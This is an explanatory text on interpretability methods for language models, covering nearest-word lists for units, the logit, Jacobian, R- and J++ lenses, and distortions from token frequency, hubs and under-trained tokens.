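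In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used the same statistic to find late-layer units that promote or suppress a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single digits. The suppressing units typically come after the promoting ones. One unit lowers the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A reader has to work out that rule from the whole list, because no single token shows it.

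### Effects outside the list

Gurnee and colleagues also found units that act through later layers. Some control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which in practice switches the head on or off. Such a unit can greatly change the prediction by changing what the head adds to the stream, but its output list does not include that effect. Later layers can also cancel a unit's direct effect.

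The final prediction also depends on many units at once. In the Wikipedia model, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's units were active on a typical text. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top word for the layer's combined output was not the top word of any single unit in that layer. Duan and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to remove toxic language by switching off the 500 units whose output vectors most resembled a direction for toxicity. The average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3. They conclude that the remaining units can produce the same content in combination, even if none of them looks toxic alone.

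An input list can also miss what a unit responds to. One of the units that Gurnee and colleagues describe fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. The comma's embedding is in the residual stream at the previous position, so the unit can detect the comma only through information that an attention head has copied to the current position, and that information need not resemble the comma's embedding. Other units respond to the current token's position in the text, which no word in the vocabulary represents.

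## Listing the words nearest to an activation vector

An activation vector, unlike a unit's weight vectors, is specific to one token in one text, so two uses of the same word can have different nearest words.

### One list per word or one per occurrence

The early lists did not depend on context. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch*, trained a network on Wikipedia to tell real passages from passages with the middle word replaced. They listed the ten nearest neighbours of several words in its embedding table. The neighbours of "France" included "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany", and those of "reddish" included "greenish" and "bluish". In a network trained only on a small labelled task, the neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "thickets", so the sensible lists came from the training on ordinary text.

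The neighbours of "scratched" included "nailed", "smashed" and "ripped". These fit the meaning of "scratched" in "a scratched car" but not in "a horse scratched from a race". All the meanings of a spelling share one embedding, so the ten nearest words may not reflect a rarer one.

ELMo, a model built from LSTMs that read a sentence in both directions, gives each occurrence of a word its own vector. *Deep Contextualized Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compares it with GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. GloVe's neighbours for "play" included "game", "football" and "multiplayer", but nothing from the theatre. With ELMo, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about baseball was "play" in another sentence about a player's skill. When the sentence was about a Broadway play, the nearest neighbour was "play" in a sentence about actors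 and their roles.

Peters and colleagues also measured how well the vectors separate senses. They averaged the vectors of occurrences that people had labelled with the same sense, then gave each new occurrence the sense with the nearest average. This method had an F1 score of 69.0 with ELMo's second layer and 67.4 with its first, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the first sense in the dictionary. The vectors therefore carry information about senses, but the improvement over ignoring context is smaller than the "play" example suggests.

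These neighbours reflect a whole layer, because all 1,024 entries in an ELMo vector contribute to the distance between two occurrences. The two senses of "play" could be far apart because of small differences in hundreds of entries, none of which would stand out if a researcher highlighted text by its activations. One entry might also separate the senses perfectly but have little influence on which sentences are nearest. To find such an entry, a researcher would have to compare each entry's activations across sentences.

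### The logit lens

ELMo's neighbours are words in other sentences, which a reader has to interpret. A lens instead turns the vector into scores for the words in the vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which dates from 2020 ("logit" is another name for a token's score before the softmax). It takes the residual stream after a middle layer, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding table U. If v is the stream vector, the scores are, apart from the normalisation,

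U v.

As with lists made from weights, the words make sense only if the intermediate layer uses roughly the same directions as the last layer. This is often true of late layers and less often of early ones.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) made a vector for each of 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B by averaging the model's activations over stories about that emotion and subtracting the average for all the emotions. The logit lens began to give legible words for these vectors only around layers 22 to 26 of 46, but much of the pattern of similarity between emotions was already in the embedding table. Illegible words in an early layer therefore do not show that the information is missing.

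Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens "often brittle". Their tuned lens adds a map for each layer, trained to make the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This can hide intermediate steps. If a model has to work out one fact to reach another, training pushes the map to show the second fact early, but not to show the first.

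### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) presents a lens based on cause and effect. The lens uses a Jacobian, a table of numbers that describes how a small change to the stream at a middle layer would change the stream at the final layer. The table has a row for each entry of the final vector and a column for each entry of the middle one. Each number is the change in one final entry per unit of change in one middle entry.

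The Jacobian is different at every token in every text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compute it for many tokens in 1,000 prompts, measuring the effect on the final stream both at the same token and at later ones, and average the results into a single matrix J for each layer. The word scores are then

U J v,

with the usual normalisation before U. If J leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

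Suppose the stream has only two entries. The unembedding vector of "river" is (1, 0), that of "money" is (0, 1), and the middle layer's state is v = (2, 1). The logit lens gives "river" a score of 2 and "money" a score of 1. Now suppose that, on average, the later layers turn each unit of the first entry into 0.5 of the first final entry and 1 of the second, and each unit of the second entry into 0.5 of the first final entry and nothing else. Then

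J v = (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, 1 × 2 + 0 × 1) = (1.5, 2),

and "money" comes out on top. The state is the same, but the lens now allows for what later layers usually do with it.

An average can be wrong about particular cases. The J in this example could be the average of two contexts in which the later layers behave quite differently:

| | Score of "river" | Score of "money" |
|---|---|---|
| First context | 2.5 | 0 |
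| Second context | 0.5 | 4 |
| Average, as the lens shows it | 1.5 | 2 |

The lens puts "money" first in both contexts, although the state makes only "river" more likely in the first. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately average across contexts because they want to know what a state generally makes the model more likely to say, not how the model uses it in one prompt.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out a second approximation. A Jacobian describes small changes near the point where it was computed, but the lens multiplies J by the entire state, which is not a small change. The scores are therefore better for ranking words than for predicting how much a word's probability will rise.

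### How well the Jacobian lens works

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word at a range of layers was "orange". In the last few layers, the top word was "edly", the next piece of "crookedly". When the model had to think about 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the list showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared. So the list can show something that is neither the current word nor the next one.

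They also tested whether the listed words affect the model's answers. The model answered "Soccer" when asked to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" was already prominent in the list just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equally large "Rugby" component, the model's output changed to "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 88 percent of trials.

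Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones. They describe the logit lens as quite useful in practice but somewhat less reliable. Even with the Jacobian lens, the words are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that near the end of the model, the list becomes close to the model's output and adds little.

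Results on other models have been mixed. In a commentary published by Anthropic, Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on a small Qwen model, using six sets of prompts and a score that is higher when the expected word becomes readable earlier and at more depths. The Jacobian lens scored higher on all six sets. For misspelled words, where the expected word is the correct spelling, it scored 0.781 and the logit lens scored 0.432.

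*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite result. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token at all 11 layers tested, whether J was fitted on 30 sequences or 150. This is partly because J averages over effects on all later tokens, which makes it poorly suited to recovering only the next one. The fit also used far fewer texts than Anthropic's 1,000 prompts. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the newer lens is better for every model and purpose.

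### Early layers and noisy averages

The noise in early layers could mean that those layers contain nothing a word could describe, or that the lens is failing to find it. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* provides evidence for the second explanation. To compute a Jacobian, a program works backwards from the final layer, and errors can build up along the way, so the earliest layers suffer most. The R-lens makes three changes to this backward calculation and leaves the model's ordinary computation alone:

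- It treats the number that normalisation divides by as a constant.
- It treats the curved part of the activation function as a constant, so that the function becomes a simple multiplication.
- In a gated unit, it splits the credit for the activation equally between the two readings.

To illustrate the last change, if the gate contributes 3 and the other reading is 2, the activation is their product, 6. Multiplying each factor by the ordinary derivative with respect to it gives 6 for each, or 12 in total, which is twice the activation. The R-lens assigns 3 to each, for a total of 6.

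The test prompts came in five kinds, each with a word that the model ought to represent without having seen it in the text. In "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", for example, that word is "Mars". The R-lens had the word in its top ten more often than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest of each of the two types tested, and its lead grew with the size of the model. Some of the individual differences were large:

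| Token | Word in the list | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | Japan | From layer 2 | From layer 14 |
| Jordan (Michael) | basketball | From layer 4 | From layer 20 |
| aganst | against | First at layer 4 | Never at this token |
| Verona | Italy | First at about layer 5 | Outside the top 1,000 |

An R-lens list no longer measures the average effect of a small change, because the altered calculation is not a true derivative. A separate test is therefore needed to check whether the model uses the directions the R-lens finds. The R-lens's developers ran such a test on 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate word from the activations near the end of the prompt. On nearly all models, this lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's direction for the same word.

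That supports the R-lens in general, but it doesn't support every early reading. A model may link "sushi" with "Japan" at layer 2 whether or not the question calls for it. The removal test targeted the second-to-last token of each prompt, so it does not show whether "Japan" at the token "sushi" contributed to the answer.

The averaging is another source of noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a few pairs of positions account for most of the Jacobian's total size, and that the rest mainly add noise when all pairs are weighted equally. It also finds that the lens naturally favours words the model is about to produce.

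The J++ lens addresses this by weighting the average. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor word lists. The result is still one matrix per layer for all texts, so the J++ lens can still fail as in the "river" and "money" example.

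The J++ lens also includes the R-lens's changes and then filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report preliminary results in which it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. The filter makes lists easier to read, but a filtered list may look equally tidy at every layer, even where a top ten full of stray fragments would have shown that the lens was not working.

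Researchers rarely need to fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia has offered the Jacobian lens since July 2026 and the J++ lens since October. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides Jacobian and R-lenses for eight models, all fitted on 25 prompts. Two published lenses for the same model may list somewhat different words, so it helps to check how many prompts each was fitted on.

### Reading a single unit through a lens

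A list for the whole stream cannot show what one unit contributes. But J converts any vector from its layer, including a unit's output vector. The scores

U J w_out

form a nearest-word list for the unit. Unlike the plain list, U w_out, this one includes the average response of the later layers, which matters most for units in the early and middle layers of the model. If the unit's output vector were the (2, 1) of the earlier example, the plain list would put "river" first and the lens would put "money" first.

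This list is made from weights, so it is the same for every text, but a negative activation reverses its order. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens this way in their November 2026 study of what single units add to the stream.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads other directions in the stream in two ways, both of which would also work for a unit. The first ranks all tokens by their scores and reports both ends of the list. Such a list can include several words with nearly the same vector, such as "soccer" and "football". The second reduces this repetition by looking for a small set of tokens whose lens vectors (the rows of U J), added together with positive weights, approximate the direction. Because the weights must be positive, the researcher should first reverse the sign of w_out for a unit that acts mainly through negative activations.

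Averaging is a more serious problem for units than for whole states, because many units fire only in particular kinds of text. Suppose the unit with output vector (2, 1) fires only in the first of the two contexts in the table above. It then raises "river" every time it fires and never raises "money", yet the lens puts "money" first. Averaging the Jacobian only over tokens where the unit fires would fix this, but would require a separate J for each unit. Researchers can check the list with less compute by changing the unit's activation in a few texts where it normally fires and seeing whether the top words become more or less likely.

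Comparing the list with highlighted text is not an adequate check. At least 52 percent of Hollowell's emotion vectors activated most strongly on a structural token that names no concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion's name, activation peaked on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. A unit with "desperate" in its list may activate most strongly on a comma without the list being wrong.

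### What a model might say and what else it represents

The Jacobian lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output, so it is bound to miss information that the model uses but is unlikely to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next. When they prompted it to predict the next word, it produced "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the lists. When they asked instead what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model needed the grammatical information for both answers, but the lens showed it only when the model was going to name the part of speech.

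Gurnee and colleagues also estimated how much of a state the lens accounts for. They approximated activation vectors by combining a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. These combinations explained at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations at any layer. The limit on the number of vectors matters because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has entries. Enough lens vectors could therefore reproduce almost any state, and the word list would mean nothing.

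A small share of the variation can still have a large effect on the model's output. In one experiment, researchers made a vector for each concept in a set from the model's state after the request "Tell me about [concept]." A combination of 16 lens vectors explained only 6 to 7 percent of a typical concept vector. But when the researchers used that part to swap one concept for another, the new word reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they used the rest of the vector at the same strength.

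This is good evidence that the lens finds what determines the answers the model outputs. It is weaker evidence about everything else the model does, because the test measured success by the word the model output, and the lens selects directions by their effect on words. Gurnee and colleagues report that when they suppress the part of the model's activations that the lens can describe, the model still writes fluently and makes sense of its input, but its complex reasoning suffers. Units that track grammar, position or punctuation are therefore likely to have uninformative lists through any lens of this kind, however consistently they fire.

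The list may not show a word in full, even when the model is ready to output it, because each lens vector stands for only one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photoperiodism" (the response of organisms to day length), which a tokeniser may split into several pieces. The list for a unit that promotes this word might show only a fragment such as "photo", and a reader could easily conclude that the unit is about cameras.

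## Frequency bias and other distortions in word lists

Some words appear in nearest-word lists whatever vector the researcher starts from. The clearest case is the list for a vector of zeros, which has no direction and so cannot be nearer to one word than to another. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) made such a list in *Backward Lens* while studying what GPT-2 Medium learns from a single training step, which pushed the model to finish "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona". The step adds a vector to the weights of each unit in a feed-forward layer, or subtracts one from them, and Katz and colleagues put these vectors through the logit lens.

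| Vector | Length | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the longest | 1.212 | Paris, Paris, Marse | ufact, Logged, otomy |
| One of the shortest | 0.001 | ",", the, and | VIDIA, advertisement, Magikarp |
| Zeros | 0 | ",", the, and | VIDIA, advertisement, Companies |

("Paris" presumably appears twice because the vocabulary has it with and without a leading space.)

The long vector's list shows what the step changed. The other two lists carry no information about their vectors, but a reader who saw only one of them might conclude that the unit promotes common function words.

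### Where the zero-vector list comes from

GPT-2's final normalisation multiplies each entry by its gain, then adds a learned vector b, called the bias. Nearest-word lists often leave out the bias. If the input is all zeros, only b is left, and the score of token t is b · u_t.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, compared these dot products with word counts from the training text. In GPT-2 Small the rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the top of the zero-vector list is roughly a list of the most common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens with longer unembedding vectors in GPT-2 tend to have more negative dot products with b, and so to fall nearer the bottom of the list. Many of the longest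 vectors belong to very rare tokens.

Very short vectors give almost the same list because of how GPT-2 normalises them. It adds 0.00001 to the variance of the entries before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. For a vector of 1,024 entries with a length of 0.001, that constant is about 10,000 times the variance, so the vector stays tiny and b largely determines the list. When Katz and colleagues rescaled their vectors before applying the lens, the word they were looking for became more prominent.

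The model adds the bias b once per prediction, however many units are active, so a single unit's list should leave it out. Without b, a zero vector correctly gives every token a score of zero. A lens list for the whole residual stream should include b, because b is part of the model's real prediction. Llama models have no such bias, so the problem does not arise.

The size of the effect also varies within the GPT-2 family. Kobayashi and colleagues removed b and used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the model's average predictions were from the word frequencies in its training text. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small and to 0.34 in Medium, but only to 0.17 in the two largest models. Fine-tuning can also change the bias. After they trained GPT-2 Small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between b · u_t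 and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Someone comparing lists from before and after such training, with the bias included, could mistake the new text's common words for something a unit had learned.

### Long vectors and short vectors

Even with the bias left out, some tokens are more likely to appear than others. The typical size of the dot product between a random direction and a token's vector is proportional to the vector's length, so tokens with long vectors reach both ends of the list more often. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, nearly all with vectors of the same length. For a random direction, an ordinary token has a 0.02 percent chance of reaching the top ten, which requires a score about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. If a token's vector is twice as long, its scores vary twice as much, so the same score is only about 1.75 standard deviations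 above zero for that token, and its chance is about 4 percent. In a layer of 3,072 units, it would be in the top ten for more than 100 of them, even if their weights were random.

Such a token's place on an output list is accurate, but it is weak evidence about what the unit is for.

Which tokens have long vectors depends on the model and on the table. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which frequent tokens had shorter embeddings than rare ones, and GPT-2's shared table fits that pattern among its longest vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that in OLMo-1B, after 20 billion tokens of training, the length of the unembedding vectors rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens. The model's separate embedding table had barely changed from its starting values,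 with most lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found that in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, tokens that appeared more often in training had longer embeddings. So a researcher cannot apply one model's correction to another without first plotting length against frequency.

### Directions that many tokens share

The vectors in a vocabulary table are usually not centred on zero. Write each one as u_t = m + r_t, where m is the average over the vocabulary and r_t is what distinguishes token t. Then

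w · u_t = w · m + w · r_t.

The term w · m is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the order of a dot-product list. It does affect a cosine list, because the cosine divides by the length of u_t. Suppose w has length 1 and w · m is 0.5. A token unrelated to the unit, with w · r_t = 0 and a vector of length 1, has a cosine of 0.5. A token that matches the unit, with w · r_t = 0.3 and a vector of length 2, has a cosine of 0.4 and ranks lower because its vector is longer.

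Dot-product lists have a different problem, which comes from directions that separate common tokens from rare ones. In GPT-2 Small, b is close to such a direction. If a unit's output vector has even a small component along it, common tokens all move up the list. Kobayashi and colleagues removed this one direction from the vectors in BERT base, and the average cosine between pairs of tokens fell from 0.15 to 0.09.

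However, frequency probably involves more than one direction. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) splits the unembedding table into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the table extends along each. The directions at both ends of that order influenced frequent tokens much more than the middle ones did. Rare and randomly chosen tokens were far less sensitive to the directions at the ends.

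### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Developers often build a tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a username that was common in the first may be almost absent from the second. The usual way of building a vocabulary also leaves fragments, because it merges neighbouring pieces into longer tokens but keeps the pieces. "Magikarp" is probably a fragment left over from the token " SolidGoldMagikarp".

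Land and Bartolo searched for such tokens in a wide range of open models. They used the weights to pick the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary, then gave the model repetitive prompts that would make it produce almost any normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1 percent. Typically 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary failed the test. They confirmed 14 tokens in Pythia 6.7B, 49 in GPT-2 Medium, 556 in Llama-3-8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. GPT-J, Phi-2 and GPT-2 all use the same tokeniser, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed only in the first two, so a list of faulty tokens for one model may not hold for another with the same tokeniser.

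Tokens that never come next in the training data distort output lists as a group. At every training step, the model learns to lower the scores of the tokens that did not come next, so training keeps pushing these tokens' unembedding vectors away from the model's average output. Because the vectors all get nearly the same pushes, they end up pointing in a similar direction. If a unit's output vector has a small component along that direction, dozens of these tokens can appear at one end of its list and look like a theme.

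In a separate embedding table, a token that never appears in the text gets no such pushes. Its vector usually starts short and stays unchanged, unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero. A dot-product input list will therefore rarely include the token, but a cosine list ignores length and may include it because of its vector's random starting direction.

Faulty tokens can also mislead automatic searches. Avrahamy and colleagues searched for directions close to a unit's weight vector whose word scores had high kurtosis. The search often returned under-trained tokens with extremely long vectors, so they had to exclude the known ones before starting.

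### Hubs

Even without faulty tokens, nearest-neighbour lists in many dimensions tend to repeat the same few points, called hubs, far more often than average. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) generated 10,000 random points with normally distributed coordinates and listed the five nearest neighbours of each by Euclidean distance. Points appear on five lists on average in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the counts were almost symmetrical around five, with a skewness of 0.118 (zero means symmetry). The skewness was 2.055 in 20 dimensions and 19.210 in 100, where some points appeared on hundreds of lists.

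The hubs were the points closest to the centre. In many dimensions, two random points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 10 from the centre, and two typical points are about 14.1 apart. A point only 8.6 from the centre is about 13.2 from a typical point, so it has an advantage on nearly every list. Real data show the same pattern more weakly. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the number of dimensions and the skewness.

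In *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in the unembedding tables of five language models. They listed each token's ten nearest tokens and called a token a hub if it appeared on at least 100 of these lists.

| Model | Hubs by Euclidean distance | Hubs after scaling all vectors to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 219 | 213 |
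| OLMo-7B | 182 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 121 | 131 |
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 154 | 157 |

One token in Llama appeared on 75,630 lists, well over half of the vocabulary. The leading hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and a token spelled "madeupword0000" in OPT. How often a hub appeared on lists had no clear relation to its frequency in text. Ranking by dot product still produced 82 hubs in Pythia and 115 in Llama.

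A nearest-word list shows the tokens whose vectors are closest to a unit's weight vector. The squared Euclidean distance between a weight vector w and a token vector u_t is |w|² + |u_t|² − 2 w · u_t. If the lengths of the token vectors vary more than the dot products do, the tokens with the shortest vectors will be nearest to every unit.

Nielsen and colleagues got a different result for the comparison the model uses to predict the next token, between the final state and the unembedding table. They took the ten likeliest next tokens for 50,000 short contexts. Again a few tokens, or hubs, dominated, but these were "the", "and", commas and line breaks, which were good guesses. On one set of contexts, Pythia was right 39 percent of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28 percent when it was not. The hubs also matched word frequencies in the particular kind of text, not just in English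 generally. So "the" on a late-layer lens list may well be what the model is about to predict, but that would not explain why the word appears on a list of a token's nearest neighbours.

### Frequent words look less alike than they are

Frequency also distorts comparisons between occurrences of words, such as the ELMo neighbours of "play". In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The researchers классified a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the word was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54 percent of the pairs, but only 25 percent had a cosine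 above the threshold.

The gap remained when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses, so it is not fully explained by the fact that frequent words tend to have more senses. They also found that the vectors of a frequent word are more spread out. Across 39,621 words, the radius of the smallest sphere containing the vectors of ten occurrences of a word had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A list of nearest occurrences may therefore leave out uses of a common word that mean the same thing, and a reader could take their absence as a sign that the model separates two senses.

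Adding word frequency as a correction to a linear model that predicts human similarity ratings from the cosine barely helped, raising the explained variance from 44.3 to 44.6 percent. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes another proposal, which discounts the length of each vector according to the word's frequency, and reports that it fixes the underestimate.

### Counting highlighted tokens

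The same bias affects highlighting when a researcher summarises the coloured tokens by counting them. Suppose a corpus contains 50,000 uses of "the" and 10 of "Titanic", and a unit fires on 1 percent of the uses of "the" and 9 of the uses of "Titanic". Sorting by count puts "the" first, with 500 firings to 9, while sorting by firing rate puts "Titanic" first, with 90 percent to 1 percent.

The rate is usually the better guide to what the unit detects, but it is unreliable for rare tokens. If the unit fires on nine of a token's ten uses, a 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 60 to 98 percent. If "zeppelin" occurs once and the unit fires on it, its rate is 100 percent and it tops the list, though its interval runs from about 21 to 100 percent. A large corpus contains thousands of tokens that occur once. If there are 5,000 of them and the unit fires at random on one token in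 a thousand, about five will have a rate of 100 percent by chance. Researchers can require a minimum number of uses, which excludes rare words, or sort by the lower end of the interval. The second method ranks "Titanic" first, "zeppelin" second and "the" last.

The 500 firings on "the" still need an explanation. If the unit fires on 0.1 percent of all tokens, it fires on "the" ten times as often as on an average token, and "the" accounts for half of its firings. These firings might all come just before the name of a ship. Reading a few of the excerpts would reveal that pattern, which neither way of sorting would show.

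### Corrections and their costs

Subtracting the average vector from every vector in the table takes little compute and removes the shared component from cosine lists, but it does not change the order of a dot-product list. The result also depends on how the average is weighted. Rare tokens dominate if every vocabulary item counts once, while common words dominate if items are weighted by use.

Scaling every token vector to length one stops long vectors from dominating, but the benefit is hard to predict. In the figures from Nielsen and colleagues, it removed nearly all the hubs in OLMo but produced no net reduction in Llama. Scaling also means that an output list no longer ranks tokens by the unit's effect on their scores, and it treats nearly empty vectors the same as well-trained ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that information about a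 token's count was still recoverable after normalisation.

A more general approach measures how unusual a token's score is for that token. The researcher scores the token against many comparison vectors, subtracts the mean of those scores from the token's score for the unit, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a unit gives "the" a score of 3 and "Titanic" a score of 1.5. If the comparison scores for "the" have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, its corrected score is 1. If those for "Titanic" have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its corrected score is 5.

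If the comparison vectors are random and favour no direction, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the length of the token's vector, so the correction ranks tokens in the same order as cosine similarity. Other units from the same layer are more useful for comparison, because their scores also reflect shared directions and hubs. But if many units in the layer really do promote a word, the correction hides it for all of them.

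Masking under-trained tokens takes little effort once someone has identified them for a given model. But Land and Bartolo left some kinds of token out of their tests, including incomplete pieces of characters and tokens that the tokeniser never produces from text, so a mask built only from their confirmed cases would miss these. Masking can also hide a unit's real function. Land and Bartolo suggest that the direction the under-trained tokens share lets the model give very low scores to tokens that are never correct. If a unit contributes to this, the under-trained tokens filling its list would reflect its function.

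Finally, a researcher can rank each token only against others of similar frequency. This requires token counts, but many developers do not publish their training data. For GPT-2, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses a token's position in the vocabulary as a substitute, since later entries tend to be rarer (position has a rank correlation of −0.725 with frequency in a 9-billion-token corpus). However, every frequency band has a top-ranked token, so the method lists rare words even for a unit that affects only common ones.

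### Units that do track frequency

Frequency is the main effect for some units, though all of these corrections treat it as a nuisance. The frequency-tracking units that Ferrando and colleagues describe, for example, should have common words at one end of their lists. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) similarly reports that outlier dimensions, the few entries of the final layer's vectors that take extreme values, favoured frequent tokens in most of the models studied. Setting them to zero in Pythia-12B made the model predict frequent tokens less often and rare ones more often.

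If a unit writes mainly along the frequency direction, its uncorrected list of common words is accurate. After a researcher removes that direction, the list shows whichever tokens best match the small remainder of the vector, and it may well look more specific and interesting than the original.

Before correcting anything, it makes sense to compare a unit's scores with log frequency across the whole vocabulary. Shared directions will give many units some correlation, but if this unit's is much stronger than its neighbours', the correlation describes the unit better than any ten-word list would.

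## Units that respond to several things

Even after a researcher has dealt with frequency, hubs and faulty tokens, some displays make no sense as a whole. In an invented example, ten of a unit's top 20 excerpts come from recipes and the other ten from court judgments, and its nearest-word list reads "simmer", "plaintiff", "garlic", "appeal". Extending either display brings up more cooking and more law, but nothing that connects them. A reader would call this unit polysemantic. But several different arrangements inside a model can produce such displays, and not all of them are a reason to give up on single units.

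### Four kinds of mixed display

A unit's excerpts may form two groups only because one word has two senses. For example, a unit may fire on every "bank", whether the word refers to a river or to money. If it stays inactive on "shore" and "lender", the two groups reflect the ambiguity of the English word. If it fires on both, the unit responds to two meanings that share only a spelling.

A unit can also respond to unrelated topics because the same word can come next in each. The "John" unit described earlier responds to text about both password cracking and the New Testament, where "John" can be the next word. Cammarata describes a similar problem with a unit for the Titanic. Some of its activations seemed unrelated to the ship, but the unit was often detecting that "boat" came next. His tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text. *NeuronScope* could make the same mistake because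 it tells its describing model to consider only earlier words.

In gated units, positive and negative activations can have different roles. Avrahamy and colleagues analyse unit 9,005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Its activation is positive on technical text about comparison and negation, such as C code full of minus signs or the statement that x − y equals x + (−y). It is negative on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". A positive activation promotes "positive", "negative", dashes and the symbols that close a block of code. A negative one promotes "wasn't", "waiting", "until" and its Spanish and French equivalents. Sorting excerpts by activation size regardless of sign would mix programming with history, while a separate page for each sign would be coherent.

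The remaining units have unrelated triggers. Their activation has the same sign for each trigger, and neither the current word nor the next one connects the texts. The standard example is a unit in an image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. These units are the main concern because a reader who knows one trigger can't infer the others. But a reader can only conclude that the triggers are unrelated by ruling out the alternatives, and may have missed a connection.

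### Why researchers gave up on single units

Shone and Dunlap list three observations that led researchers away from studying individual units. First, units fired on unrelated inputs, and descriptions of them fitted poorly or changed with the dataset, as in the BERT study. Second, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate units across layers. Third, some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many units at once.

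Measurements also found few interpretable units. In 2023 Anthropic studied a small one-layer language model and scored its units on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median unit scored 0, which Cammarata explains meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's project to describe the units of GPT-2, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

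Superposition, in which a layer represents more things than it has units, offered an explanation. Suppose a layer has four units, and the network gives each of six things its own pair of units. Cats switch on units 1 and 2, and cars switch on units 1 and 3. Unit 1 then responds to both, although they are unrelated, and later layers can use units 2 and 3 to tell them apart. When a cat and a car appear together, units 2 and 3 are both on, which is also the code for a third thing, so later layers may wrongly detect it. If most things rarely appear together, such errors are rare, and the network can detect six things with four units.

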